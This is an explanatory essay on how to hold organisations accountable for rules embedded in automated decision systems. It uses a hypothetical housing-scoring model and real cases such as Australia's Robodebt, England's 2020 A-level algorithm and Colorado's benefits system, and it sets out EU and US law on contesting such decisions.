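# Holding AI accountable for policy-level decisions that no individual can contest

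## What a policy-level decision is

A policy-level decision sets how an organisation will treat a whole population, or a segment of it, before anyone opens an individual case. Governments and banks have always made such decisions, for example when setting a pension age or the minimum deposit for a mortgage. AI systems have made them more numerous and harder to see. Before a landlord or a welfare office starts scoring people with software, somebody has already decided what the software predicts, which people it groups together and how low a score leads to refusal. Those choices then affect thousands of applicants, each of whom receives what looks like a decision about them alone.

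Most legal protection against automated decisions belongs to individuals. Someone who has been refused may be able to make an individual appeal, which asks for an explanation, review or reversal of the decision in their own case. This is a sensible remedy when the file contains a mistake, but a poor one when the file is accurate, the software ran as its owners intended, and the complaint is about what they intended. Policy-level accountability means bringing the rule itself to someone who can change it, and then correcting the decisions it has already produced.

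### Rule, segment, threshold and target

Suppose a large housing company receives 10,000 applications in a year. It scores each one with a model bought from a software firm and refuses everyone who scores below 600. The software firm is the provider (the organisation that builds the system), and the housing company is the deployer (the organisation that uses it to make decisions).

Someone has to choose what the model predicts, which is called its target. Suppose the target is whether a tenant will miss a rent payment in the first year. The company wants to know who will be a good tenant, but nobody keeps records of that, whereas missed payments are on file. The target therefore differs a little from what the company wants to know. For example, a tenant who pays a week late because their wages arrive late may count the same as one who stops paying altogether.

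The threshold is the score at which treatment changes, here 600. The model does not determine it. A company could use the same scores to refuse people below 560, or to ask those between 560 and 600 for a larger deposit. The company has to decide how much unpaid rent it will accept and how many reliable tenants it is willing to turn away to avoid it, because no statistic can settle that.

A segment is a group that a system forms or uses to treat its members alike, whether or not they know they belong to it. The threshold creates two segments, and the model contains others. If the model awards fewer points to anyone with less than two years of credit history, people with short histories form a segment, although hardly any of them would think of themselves that way. A recent immigrant and a recent graduate may both belong to it and have nothing else in common.

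The rule combines these choices into one instruction, which here is to predict missed rent, mark down short credit histories and refuse applicants who score below 600. A single prediction system therefore contains a target, a threshold, some segments and the rule that joins them, and fixing one may leave a fault in another. For example, lowering the threshold will let more people in but won't correct a badly chosen target.

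Suppose the applicants fall into two groups, A and B, which differ in a characteristic that discrimination law protects. An outsider uses these groups to look at the results. They are not segments, because the model never sees the characteristic.

| | Applicants | Pass rate | Score 600 or more | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 8,000 | 60% | 4,800 | 3,200 |
| Group B | 2,000 | 42% | 840 | 1,160 |

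If group B had passed at group A's rate, the company would have refused 40 per cent of group B's 2,000 members, or 800 people. It refused 1,160, so there were 360 excess refusals. Comparing pass rates cannot identify which 360 these were among the 1,160, all of whom scored below 600. The comparison also does not prove that the rule is unjustified, because the groups may differ in ways relevant to paying rent. But the disparity is a fact about the rule that does not appear in any one person's file.

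### Hearings for cases, politics for rules

Lawyers distinguished between deciding a case and making a rule long before anyone automated either. In the United States, the distinction rests on two Supreme Court decisions about taxes in Colorado. In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), property owners objected to a special tax that the city had based on facts particular to each of them, and the Court held that due process entitled them to a hearing. In *Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1915), the tax applied across the board, and the Court held that the challengers had no right to a hearing. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that once a rule covers more than a handful of people, it is impracticable to give each of them "a direct voice in its adoption". People who object to such a rule must use the political process. Congress later created a middle option, in which agencies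 take public comments before they adopt a rule.

The distinction is still good law. Zoldan (2023) explains in *Due Process and the Right to an Individualized Hearing* that it controls whether state and federal agencies owe anyone a hearing before they act. Courts have also read it into the definitions of "rule" and "order" in the federal Administrative Procedure Act, so it matters a good deal whether a piece of software legally counts as a rule. The number of people affected is not the whole test, however. In 1990 a federal appeals court required a hearing because a county had known that its change would affect one particular person.

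Zoldan reviews the standard justifications for why numbers should matter and finds each of them incomplete. One of these, from the administrative law scholar Kenneth Culp Davis, relies on the difference between adjudicative facts, which concern a particular party, and legislative facts, which are the general kind put before a committee of legislators. The distinction applies fairly well to the housing company. An applicant is the best person to ask about whether they really owe a former landlord £900, which is an adjudicative fact, but has no special knowledge of whether short credit histories predict missed rent, which is a legislative fact.

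Another justification, that people subject to a general rule can protect themselves through the political process, applies poorly here. Colorado's taxpayers knew that their neighbours had to pay the tax too, but the 1,160 people in group B receive separate letters that give them no way to find one another. A private company also has no voters, and the constitutional guarantee of due process binds only government, so the company's applicants have neither the right to a hearing recognised in *Londoner* nor the political power over rule-makers that *Bi-Metallic* relied on.

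Zoldan takes the right to a hearing to be a relic of an older doctrine against "class legislation", meaning laws that favour one group at another's expense or draw arbitrary lines between groups. If he is right, the distinction addressed something close to group B's complaint from the start. But courts discarded that doctrine in other areas of law long ago, and the history of a right does not by itself give a refused applicant a legal claim.

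### Citron's argument that automation merges the two

All this assumes that people can tell whether they are facing a general rule or a decision about their own case. In *Technological Due Process*, the law professor Danielle Citron (2008) argued that automated systems had made this assumption false. She wrote that such systems combine individual adjudication with rulemaking "while adhering to the procedural safeguards of neither".

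Citron's leading example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to determine eligibility for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and welfare. State programmers wrote the system's rules into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that ran them. The programmers changed more than nine hundred rules in the process. The system produced hundreds of thousands of incorrect determinations, many of them traceable to the translation of policy into code. She reports that the error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent before the launch to 7.4 per cent in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5 per cent.

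She then imagines a sixty-year-old food stamp recipient who lost her apartment, stayed with her sister for two weeks, and now lives on the street. Federal law still counts her as homeless, since a temporary stay of up to ninety days in someone else's home does not end that status. Homeless recipients can receive a larger allotment. A caseworker enters her details, including whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. The system classifies her as not homeless, and the caseworker adopts that result.

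The caseworker may have misrecorded the woman's stay with her sister, a programmer may have written in a rule excluding anyone who stays with relatives, or the answer about begging may have changed the result. She cannot find out which, because the system keeps no record of the facts and rules behind each step. Yet her legal rights depend on the cause. She was owed a fair hearing on the facts if they were wrong, or a chance to comment on the rule before its adoption if it was new, but in practice she gets neither. Nobody published the nine hundred changes for comment, and the programmers who made them had no authority to make policy and did not know they were making it.

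A hearing would not easily fill the gap, partly because of how courts weigh costs and benefits. American courts decide how much procedure a person is due by a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the cost to the government. Hiring an expert to analyze the program would cost far more than one household's food stamps, so a court would probably not require it. But the expert's work would help to correct every other case under the same code. When one person sues alone, the test counts the whole cost but only a small part of that benefit. Citron objects that the test is badly suited to comparing a large fixed cost with a benefit that builds up over many cases.

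Her evidence comes mostly from systems that malfunctioned. Colorado's programmers had garbled rules set out in statutes and regulations, so an auditor could in principle check the code against the text. The housing company is a harder case because no statute sets its threshold. The software and its settings are the only full statement of the rule. They work as intended, yet rule and ruling have merged as thoroughly as in Colorado.

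Coglianese and Lehr are less concerned. Their *Regulating by Robot* (2017) examined machine learning in government against the doctrines of due process, equal protection, delegation and transparency, and concluded that it "can comfortably fit within these conventional legal parameters". They added that legality is only one test, and that some uses may need further safeguards for good government. Coglianese and Lehr ask whether an agency may lawfully use such a system, while Citron asks whether the people subject to it have a working means of objecting. An agency could therefore use a system lawfully and still leave the woman in Colorado with nowhere to take her complaint.

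Citron later went further in *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021), which argued that agencies that automate give up the expertise and nimbleness that justified giving them power. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, published by Tech Policy Press, uses "invisible policymaking" to describe software design that determines outcomes across many cases without public notice or comment. It describes this as urgent now that the US Social Security Administration is centralising claims processing.

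### The individual rights now in force

European law starts from the person who receives the decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22, as adopted, gives people a right not to face decisions that an organisation makes by automated means alone, such as profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation, or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

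To contest a decision, people need some idea of how it was made. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives them a right to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted that right broadly. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) describes the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, in which an algorithm rated a woman who wanted a phone contract as financially unreliable. The company that held the data refused to explain the rating, citing trade secrets among other reasons. The Court required it to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles that had led to her result. BEUC, which represents Europe's consumer organisations, takes the ruling to mean that an explanation must be detailed enough for people to use their other rights.

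The EU's AI Act also gives people the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The European Commission publishes the current text as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than those for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III covers fields such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

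The two articles overlap only partly. Article 22 concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 covers decisions taken on the basis of a system's output, so it can apply even where an official reads the score and signs the letter. However, Article 86 provides only a right to an explanation, not a right to human review or to contest the decision. It also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so in BEUC's reading, a person entitled to an explanation under the GDPR must rely on the GDPR.

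The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI. As A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains, that regulation amended the AI Act and two laws on aviation and machinery. It did not change Article 22 of the GDPR. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* applies the AI Act generally from 2 August 2026, but it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the main duties of providers and deployers, to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. In the official text on EUR-Lex, legislators said they delayed these rules because technical standards and guidance were late and member states were slow to set up authorities.

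Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. As of December 2026, people have a right to an explanation of decisions that rest on high-risk systems, but the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk do not apply for another year. Article 113 has no provision for how the right is to work in the meantime. The deployer's duty under Article 26(11) to tell people that it is using such a system on them is also postponed, so some people who could ask for an explanation will have no reason to do so.

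Even at their strongest, both articles cover only decisions about a particular person. An applicant with a score of 585 might learn that the company predicts missed rent and refuses applicants who score below 600, and might get a mistaken debt removed. Neither article entitles that applicant to see the pass rates of groups A and B, and an appeal would ordinarily leave the rule unchanged.

### Four collective mechanisms

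Other mechanisms start from the group. In an impact assessment, an organisation studies and documents a system's likely effects and safeguards, normally before using the system. A group-level audit tests a system's outcomes across groups, as the comparison of A with B does, rather than whether any one decision was correct. Class remedies come from US lawsuits on behalf of many people. These are either class actions, which in claims for damages generally bind every member who does not opt out, or collective actions, which cover only those who opt in. In a representative challenge, an organisation brings a case in the interest of the people affected, sometimes without a mandate from any of them. A&O Shearman notes that consumer organisations in the EU have been able to bring such actions under the AI Act since 27 July 2026.

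## Why individual appeals leave the rule standing

Suppose a member of group B appeals after the housing company refuses her for a score of 585. A reviewer checks the information behind the score, including her income, the length of her credit history, and a debt to a former landlord, and finds it all accurate. The reviewer runs the model again, gets 585 again, and confirms the refusal because the company refuses everyone below 600. If all 1,160 refused members of group B appealed, the reviewer would confirm every refusal and be right each time by the only standard available, leaving the 360 excess refusals in place.

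She might argue that she is probably one of the 360, but on the figures alone the chance is 360 in 1,160, or about 31 per cent. A civil court usually requires a claim to be more likely true than not, so she and everyone else in her position would lose. With a larger disparity, the court would make a different mistake. If 700 of the 1,160 refusals were excess, the chance would be about 60 per cent, and by the same reasoning all 1,160 people would win, including 460 whom the company would have refused anyway.

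### Harms that only a group can prove

Legal scholars writing about class actions call this a probabilistic wrong: people can prove that a group was harmed but not which members were. Courts faced this problem long before AI, in cases about toxic chemicals. Statistics may show that a factory's waste caused a fifth of the cancers in a town, but no doctor can tell which patients would otherwise have stayed healthy.

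Predictive models make the problem worse because of model multiplicity: from the same records, a software firm can usually build many models that are equally accurate overall but treat particular people differently. Suppose the housing company's supplier builds a second model after leaving out one month of data. Each model is wrong about 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants, but not the same 1,000, and the woman who scored 585 on the first model scores 612 on the second. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that a single new data point, or a slight change in what the model optimises, can produce a completely different rule. Every rule has exceptions, meaning people it does not suit, and who they are depends on which rule is used.

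To tell whether she is among the 360, someone has to know whether she would have passed under a rule without the disparity. The company could have chosen any of several models that pass the two groups at similar rates, and she might pass under two of them and fail under a third. The company never decided which one it would have used, so better evidence would not settle the question, and there may be no fact about whether she would have passed. The figure of 360 also depends on a baseline, group A's pass rate, but a court can hear argument about that once, for everybody.

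Some systems can give the same person different answers. A letting agent's chatbot, built on a language model with some randomness in its replies, might recommend a flat to an applicant on Monday and steer the same applicant away from it on Tuesday. An investigator could still show, across thousands of conversations, that the chatbot steered one group away more often than others.

The harm in an aggregate wrong exists only in the sum of what an organisation did to many people, so there are no hidden victims to find. Suppose the software firm trained its model on the payment records of two million tenants without permission. The firm would have no product without those records, but the model would work just as well if any one tenant's were removed, so no tenant can show that the firm profited from theirs. American class actions ordinarily collect claims that the members already hold, so a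 harm of this kind may need new law as well as a collective procedure.

### Who appeals

Most refused applicants never reach a reviewer. Unless the company's letter mentions a threshold, they have no reason to think there is a rule to object to. The stake is also small, as it was for Citron's food stamp recipient. Nobody will pay an expert £50,000 to test the model over a £2,000 claim, however strong.

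The people who appeal are not a fair sample of those the system has treated badly. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, the law professor Aziz Huq argues that money and education will probably influence who complains. He sees no reason to expect that only people the machine was wrong about will appeal, or that those people will appeal in representative numbers.

A company may review hundreds of individual appeals and leave the disparity between groups roughly where it was. Suppose the housing company gives its reviewers some discretion, and they reverse half of the refusals they review. Members of group A appeal against 10 per cent of their 3,200 refusals, and members of group B, who have less money and less spare time, appeal against 5 per cent of their 1,160. The reviewers let in 160 people from group A and 29 from group B. Group A's pass rate rises to 62 per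 cent and group B's to about 43.5 per cent, but the excess refusals in group B rise from 360 to 371. If group B had also appealed against 10 per cent of its refusals, the excess would have fallen only to 342.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-documented case of a rule that stayed in use after losing in individual appeals. It automated income averaging, a calculation simple enough to do by hand, and used no machine learning.

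Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services took the income that employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over the period of employment, and compared the result with what the person had declared each fortnight. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first six months of a year and claims benefits in the next six, correctly declaring no income. Averaging gives her A$500 for every fortnight of the year, so she appears to have hidden income while claiming benefits.

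The department then required her to explain the discrepancy. If she did not reply, or could not find payslips that might be several years old, it treated the average as fact and raised a debt. Justice Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, adds that the department assumed she was at fault and charged a 10 per cent "recovery fee". Before 2015, compliance officers reviewed the most suspicious mismatches by hand and often asked the employer for details, work that Robodebt left to the recipient.

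In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and had recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. In-house lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income was inconsistent with the legislation.

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that reviewed federal decisions, and many who did won. According to The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017), the tribunal set aside 960 of the 2,699 debt decisions appealed in the year to March 2017. That figure covers all debts raised by Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, not only those from Robodebt. By Murphy's count, the tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29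 decisions by 30 May 2017. According to Kyrou, tribunal members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted it in about 114. These rulings together amount to roughly one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt.

One of the 431 came from Professor Terry Carney in March 2017. He had put specific legal questions to the department and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaging was unlawful. The department's lawyers found no ground for challenging him, so the department accepted the result in that case but kept averaging in all the others. It did not mention his ruling to the tribunal in later cases. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that,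 almost six years later, the official who had run the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 tribunal ruling that the debts were unenforceable.

The tribunal's structure made this easy. First-tier hearings were private and the decisions unpublished. The second tier usually published its decisions, but a case reached it only on appeal, and a recipient who had won had no reason to appeal. The department therefore decided whether a ruling against it would become public. In May 2018 somebody recommended against appealing one such ruling because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Meanwhile, about 114 decisions had gone in the department's favour, and it cited the disagreement among tribunal members to justify continuing.

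### From test cases to a Royal Commission

The first serious threat to the method came when Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, brought two test cases in the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in February 2019 over a debt of about A$4,000. Deanna Amato, a local government employee, followed in June. Centrelink had sent eight letters to her old address, and she learned of her A$2,754 debt only when the agency took her whole tax refund.

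InnovationAus' *Centrelink folds in Robodebt case* reported that the agency wiped both debts before anyone had argued either case in court. In Amato's case it used its own powers to ask her former employer and bank what she had earned, as compliance officers might have done before 2015, and found that she owed A$1.48. An ordinary appeal could hardly have ended better for her, but her lawyers continued because they wanted a ruling on the method. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019), the government announced shortly after receiving their submissions that it would stop raising debts on averaged tax data alone. On 27 November 2019 it consented to court orders that Amato's debt was invalid and agreed to pay her A$92 in interest. The scheme ended in June 2020.

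The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action on 19 November 2019. The government withdrew the A$1.763 billion in debts and promised to refund the A$751 million it had collected. In June 2021, Murphy approved a settlement of a further A$112 million, including legal costs. He also declared that a debt decision was invalid if it relied only on averaged tax data, without other evidence that the person's income was steady. The declaration covered every such decision, so nobody had to argue their own case to benefit from it.

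But the settlement paid nothing to about 202,000 of the 648,000 group members, who still lost the right to sue over the same matter. Most of them had debts that officials had calculated from payslips and bank statements rather than from averages. Murphy also remarked that a stuff-up is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy, and saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

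That evidence emerged later, through a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, which began in August 2022 and reported on 7 July 2023. It brought out many thousands of documents, including a good number that the class action's lawyers had never seen. In September 2024, two group members used these documents to seek an appeal against the first settlement. They alleged misfeasance in public office, meaning that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The parties settled again before that claim went to trial.

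Justice Beach approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026 (*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the original A$112 million, including up to A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administering the payments. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). They can take a fixed sum of A$1,000 or A$1,750, depending on whether the government kept money it was not owed, or ask for an individual assessment. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to end in March 2027 and the assessed ones to start in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*, updated October 2026), so someone with a debt from 2015 may wait thirteen years for full compensation.

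A department acting in good faith would have read Carney's decision and either appealed or stopped, and Murphy makes the same point about the tribunal's rulings in general. Some of the blame therefore belongs to officials who kept those rulings out of sight. But the tribunal could not force the department to appeal or stop, because its members could cancel only the debt in front of them.

In other ways, Robodebt was easier to contest than the housing company's rule. Its method was unlawful, and a recipient with old payslips could prove that her own debt was wrong. The applicant with a score of 585 cannot point to a mistake, and no statute requires a lower threshold.

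### England's A-level grades

In England in 2020, appeals against A-level grades were limited by design. The government had cancelled A-level exams, which decide most university places, because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator, asked schools to predict each student's grade in each subject and to rank the students in order. An algorithm then calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, based mainly on its past results and adjusted for the ability of its current students, and assigned the grades in rank order. Even a brilliant student ranked first in chemistry was unlikely to get the top grade if nobody at the school had earned it recently.

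Teachers' predictions had more weight in small classes, and alone determined grades in the smallest, because a handful of students provides too little data for statistical analysis. Small classes are more common in private schools. When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of grades were below the teachers' predictions.

Students generally had to appeal through their school. A school could appeal on the grounds that it had submitted the wrong data or that the exam board had misapplied the procedure. In limited circumstances, it could also argue that its past results were a poor guide to its current students, for instance because a boys' school had begun to admit girls. A student could not appeal against the teachers' ranking. Nor could anyone appeal against the choices that students were angry about, which were to let a school's history limit its present students and to put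 so much weight on keeping national results in line with earlier years.

The International Baccalaureate, a diploma taken by 175,000 students that year, used past school data in a similar way. According to Psyche's essay, students and parents could not appeal the predictive part of those grades.

Ofqual and the government gave way on 17 August, after four days of protest, and let students have their teachers' grades wherever those were higher. Robodebt lasted more than four years. Part of the difference must be that A-level students all got their results on the same morning and could compare them with their classmates', while people sent Robodebt letters got them separately, as the housing company's applicants do.

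Huq also argues from the A-level case that appeals can leave unfairness in place. If the algorithm favoured wealthier schools, as its critics alleged, appeals would help well-off families raise grades that were too low. Nobody appeals against a grade that is too high, so the unearned advantages would remain.

### Whether to repair the appeal or go around it

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Huq considers the main reasons for letting people insist that a human decide their case, including accuracy across the population, the person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, and the state's duty to consider everyone individually. He finds that none of them supports a general right to a human decision. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. A model is calibrated, in the usual statistical sense, if its predicted probabilities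 match how often the outcome occurs. For example, among tenants to whom it gives a 20 per cent chance of missing a payment, about 20 per cent miss one.

Calibration in that narrow sense would not help group B much. The housing company's model could be perfectly calibrated for both groups and still refuse 58 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other. If late wages count as missed rent, it would also be calibrated to the wrong thing. In his essay for Psyche, Huq also wants a review to consider whether the errors fall mostly on vulnerable people, and to make designers justify their choices against the best technology available. He thinks a compulsory audit or an ombudsman would do this better than individual lawsuits. His article *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State* gives litigation a larger role. It argues that the harms of machine learning come from "systemic design choices",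 and recommends regulation beforehand and aggregate litigation afterwards.

The essay also makes the empirical claim that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Huq traces this finding to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954, but his main example does not fit it very well. Michigan used the MiDAS system from 2013 to detect fraud in unemployment claims. The system flagged 40,195 claims by algorithm alone, and about 85 per cent of those accusations were false. Where people worked alongside the system, about 44 per cent were false. That is still a dreadful rate, and the two sets of claims may have differed, but the figures give no reason to remove human review. It seems that reviewers can catch many of a bad system's errors without fixing the system.

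Other legal scholars defend a right to contest AI decisions, including those made by private companies. They regard the chance to challenge a decision with serious consequences as part of the rule of law, so they think the right is justified even if it does not improve average accuracy. They also object to treating appeals and regulation as alternatives. The GDPR provides for both, whereas American proposals have mostly relied on audits and impact assessments and left out individual appeals. Expecting companies to handle disputes in bulk is not unrealistic, since American law already lets credit card holders dispute a charge on their bill.

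The credit card example also shows that contestation works best when the person knows the disputed fact. A cardholder knows whether she bought the television, which is what Davis called an adjudicative fact, but the woman who scored 585 doesn't know group A's pass rate. A right to contest would help her against the rule only if the reviewer could examine the rule and do something about it for other people. Huq would probably not object to that. His essay distinguishes a complaint that the machine got one person's case wrong from a complaint that it works badly in general, and he wants appeals of the second kind.

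Cen and Raghavan also start from the individual, but they change what she has to prove. Under their right to be an exception, a decision-maker may not presume that a rule suits a person merely because it is accurate on average. It must first take care to exclude the possibility that she is an exception, and must take more care when the decision could harm her more. A trivial decision would need only a brief check. Where the risk of harm is high, the decision-maker should presume that she is an exception and inflict the harm only if it is confident enough that she is not. They propose judging a rule by how individualised it is, how uncertain its predictions are and how much harm it may do.

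Their legal precedent is *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), in which the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences because a court must consider the offender's character and the circumstances of the offence. They base the right on dignity, which they understand as respect for each person as an individual.

The proposal helps someone in group B because she would not have to prove that the model was wrong about her. Cen and Raghavan argue that nobody can identify a rule's exceptions in advance, since anyone who could would correct the rule. The company would instead have to say how uncertain a score of 585 is, which it can do only by testing the model on many people. To that extent, an individual right would push the company to examine its rule.

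An appeal for an exception would not address all of her complaint, though. Exceptions are for people whom the rule fits badly, and it may fit her quite well. She may really be likely to pay a week late, in which case she objects to the target. Also, if the company found good reason to make exceptions for several hundred people just below 600, it would in effect have lowered the threshold, and it would be better to do that openly and for everyone.

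### What appeals do achieve

Appeals are still the best way to correct a fact about one person. Centrelink claimed Amato owed A$2,754, but the debt fell to A$1.48 once somebody checked her earnings. A statistical audit would not have corrected her debt. A housing applicant with somebody else's debt on her file needs a reviewer to remove it promptly. She may need one even if the rule is excellent, since a fair threshold can still produce the wrong decision if her score is wrong.

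A hearing also has some value for people who lose. The organisation has to give its reasons to the person affected, and she can answer them. Masterton complained that she had received "no information about how my debt was calculated" at the time. A proper explanation would have shown her more respect even if the debt had been real.

Appeals can also reveal patterns if somebody looks for them. The department had all 431 decisions against averaging, and they were good evidence about the method. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* now urges every federal agency whose decisions go to the tribunal to learn from the results. Parliament went further in 2024 and replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, and publish decisions with significant implications for policy. The new tribunal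 can compel an agency to attend a hearing. The president can also send an important case to a senior panel, whose decision other members must normally take into account in similar cases.

Kyrou, who led the old tribunal as it prepared for the change, said he would like to think these powers would have led the tribunal to act on Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledged that the department could have avoided a panel ruling by offering to settle. This is a considerable weakness, because Centrelink did much the same when it wiped Masterton's and Amato's debts.

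Private companies usually have no tribunal above them to notice a pattern across cases, and the complaints they receive stay in separate files unless somebody pools them. Even when pooled, appeals mostly reveal patterns of error. In Robodebt, for example, tribunal members kept finding debts that were wrong. But a reviewer at the housing company who read all 1,160 of group B's refusals would find no errors, and would have no reason to request group A's files.

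## Finding the policy choice inside the system

Anyone who objects to the housing company's rule has to say which part of it is wrong. A regulator can do little with a complaint that the algorithm is unfair, but more with a complaint that the model counts rent paid late as unpaid, because somebody chose to count it that way and could choose differently.

### Six choices to look for

The table lists six choices in roughly the order people make them. A legislator may have settled any of them in a statute, but statutes tend to use broad words such as "eligible" or "appropriate", which an agency or its supplier then has to turn into a number.

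| Choice | Who usually sets it | Document that would show it | Question that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Provider, unless a statute defines the test | Model documentation, tender specification | What exactly does the score predict, and is that what the decision is meant to be about? |
| Training data | Provider | Data description, validation report | Whose records did the provider use, who is missing, and has anyone tested the model on people here? |
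| Segments | Provider, sometimes the legislator | List of variables and their weights | Which people does the system treat alike, and does the same fact mean the same thing for all of them? |
| Threshold | Deployer or agency, or the provider by default | Configuration settings, log of changes | Who picked this number, and how many people would a different one affect? |
| Options shown to staff | Agency or deployer, with the provider | User manual, screenshots, release notes | Which lawful outcome or reason can staff not select? |
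| Exceptions allowed | Agency or deployer | Override policy, record of overrides | Who may depart from the system, what does it cost them, and how often do they do it? |

The makers of a complicated model can answer most of these questions even if nobody can explain why it gave one applicant 585. *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that engineers can describe nearly every design decision they made. They know what kinds of data they used, what the model predicts, where it fits into the office's work and what error rates they found in testing.

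*Procurement as Policy* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2019) gives real examples of most of these choices. Some courts use software to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. Nobody has complete records of that, so the usual target is whether the police will arrest the defendant again, and American police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same behaviour. Reviewers advising California's prison department found that the training data for COMPAS, a commercial tool of this kind, left out eight groups of inmates who might have greater needs, and that the tool's formulas came from a sample of people on probation in New York.

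Using one model for everybody is also a choice about how to segment the population. In 2002 the US Department of Agriculture barred several groceries serving Muslim East African communities from accepting food stamps, after software flagged their sales for possible fraud because of patterns such as large purchases made minutes apart and totals in even dollars. A newspaper reporter found ordinary explanations. Women from these communities often shopped in twos and threes, made few trips because they lacked transport, and ordered halal meat by the dollar rather than the pound, sometimes buying a whole goat.

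Rules can allow exceptions that are still hard to use. Some jurisdictions require a judge who departs from a risk score to justify it on the record. Writing the justification takes time, and the judge will look bad if the defendant later commits a crime the software predicted.

Mulligan and Bamberger would add the type of model to the list. PredPol, which dozens of American police departments bought to forecast crime, adapted a model of earthquakes and their aftershocks. Even if it is sensible to assume that tremors weaken with time and distance, burglaries need not follow the same pattern.

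When several choices could be responsible, the best test is to rerun old cases, changing one choice at a time. Suppose the housing company lowers its threshold to 560, and the pass rates rise to 70 per cent for group A and 53 per cent for group B. Excess refusals fall only from 360 to 340. Suppose it then restores the threshold but has the model predict only rent that is never paid, leaving out rent that arrives a week late. The pass rates become 62 and 57 per cent, and excess refusals fall to 100. Group B should therefore concentrate on what the model predicts, even though the refusal letters mention only the threshold.

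### Defaults that nobody adopted

Amazon sells a face-matching service called Rekognition, which police forces have used to identify suspects. It reports a match only when its confidence reaches a threshold, which Amazon set at 80 per cent by default. The American Civil Liberties Union used the default to compare photos of members of Congress with a database of people who had been arrested. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of whom were African-American or Latino. Amazon's documentation recommended a threshold of 99 per cent or more for many police uses, but it stayed at 80 per cent unless a force changed it.

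A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real suspects, and people expect public officials to settle that trade-off. A police force that uses the default threshold without ever looking at the setting still has a policy on the trade-off, but one that nobody in the force, the city council or the electorate has adopted.

Mulligan and Bamberger blame what they call a procurement mindset, in which agencies buy these systems much as they buy other goods. Purchasing law promotes value for money and fair competition between bidders. It generally lets only losing bidders challenge a contract, so someone the software misidentifies has no standing. The federal Administrative Procedure Act also exempts contracts from the public comment it requires for rules.

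Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, in which a defendant challenged a court's use of a COMPAS risk assessment in sentencing him. In 2017 the federal government's lawyer conceded that the use of gender in such assessments raised "a serious constitutional question", but urged the Supreme Court not to hear the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The Court declined to hear it. They found no sign that Wisconsin had ever deliberated about the use of gender. As far as they could tell, the state had left the decision to the company that sold it the software.

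Agencies have some excuse, since many have no staff who could assess a model, let alone design one, and a supplier's default may be perfectly good. Mulligan and Bamberger accept that agencies lack expertise and propose central teams of experts to help them across government. They also want software to show its value-laden settings to the staff who use it. They demand that an agency give reasons for the settings that affect the public, after hearing from the public. This requirement would not apply to software for managing supplies or office security.

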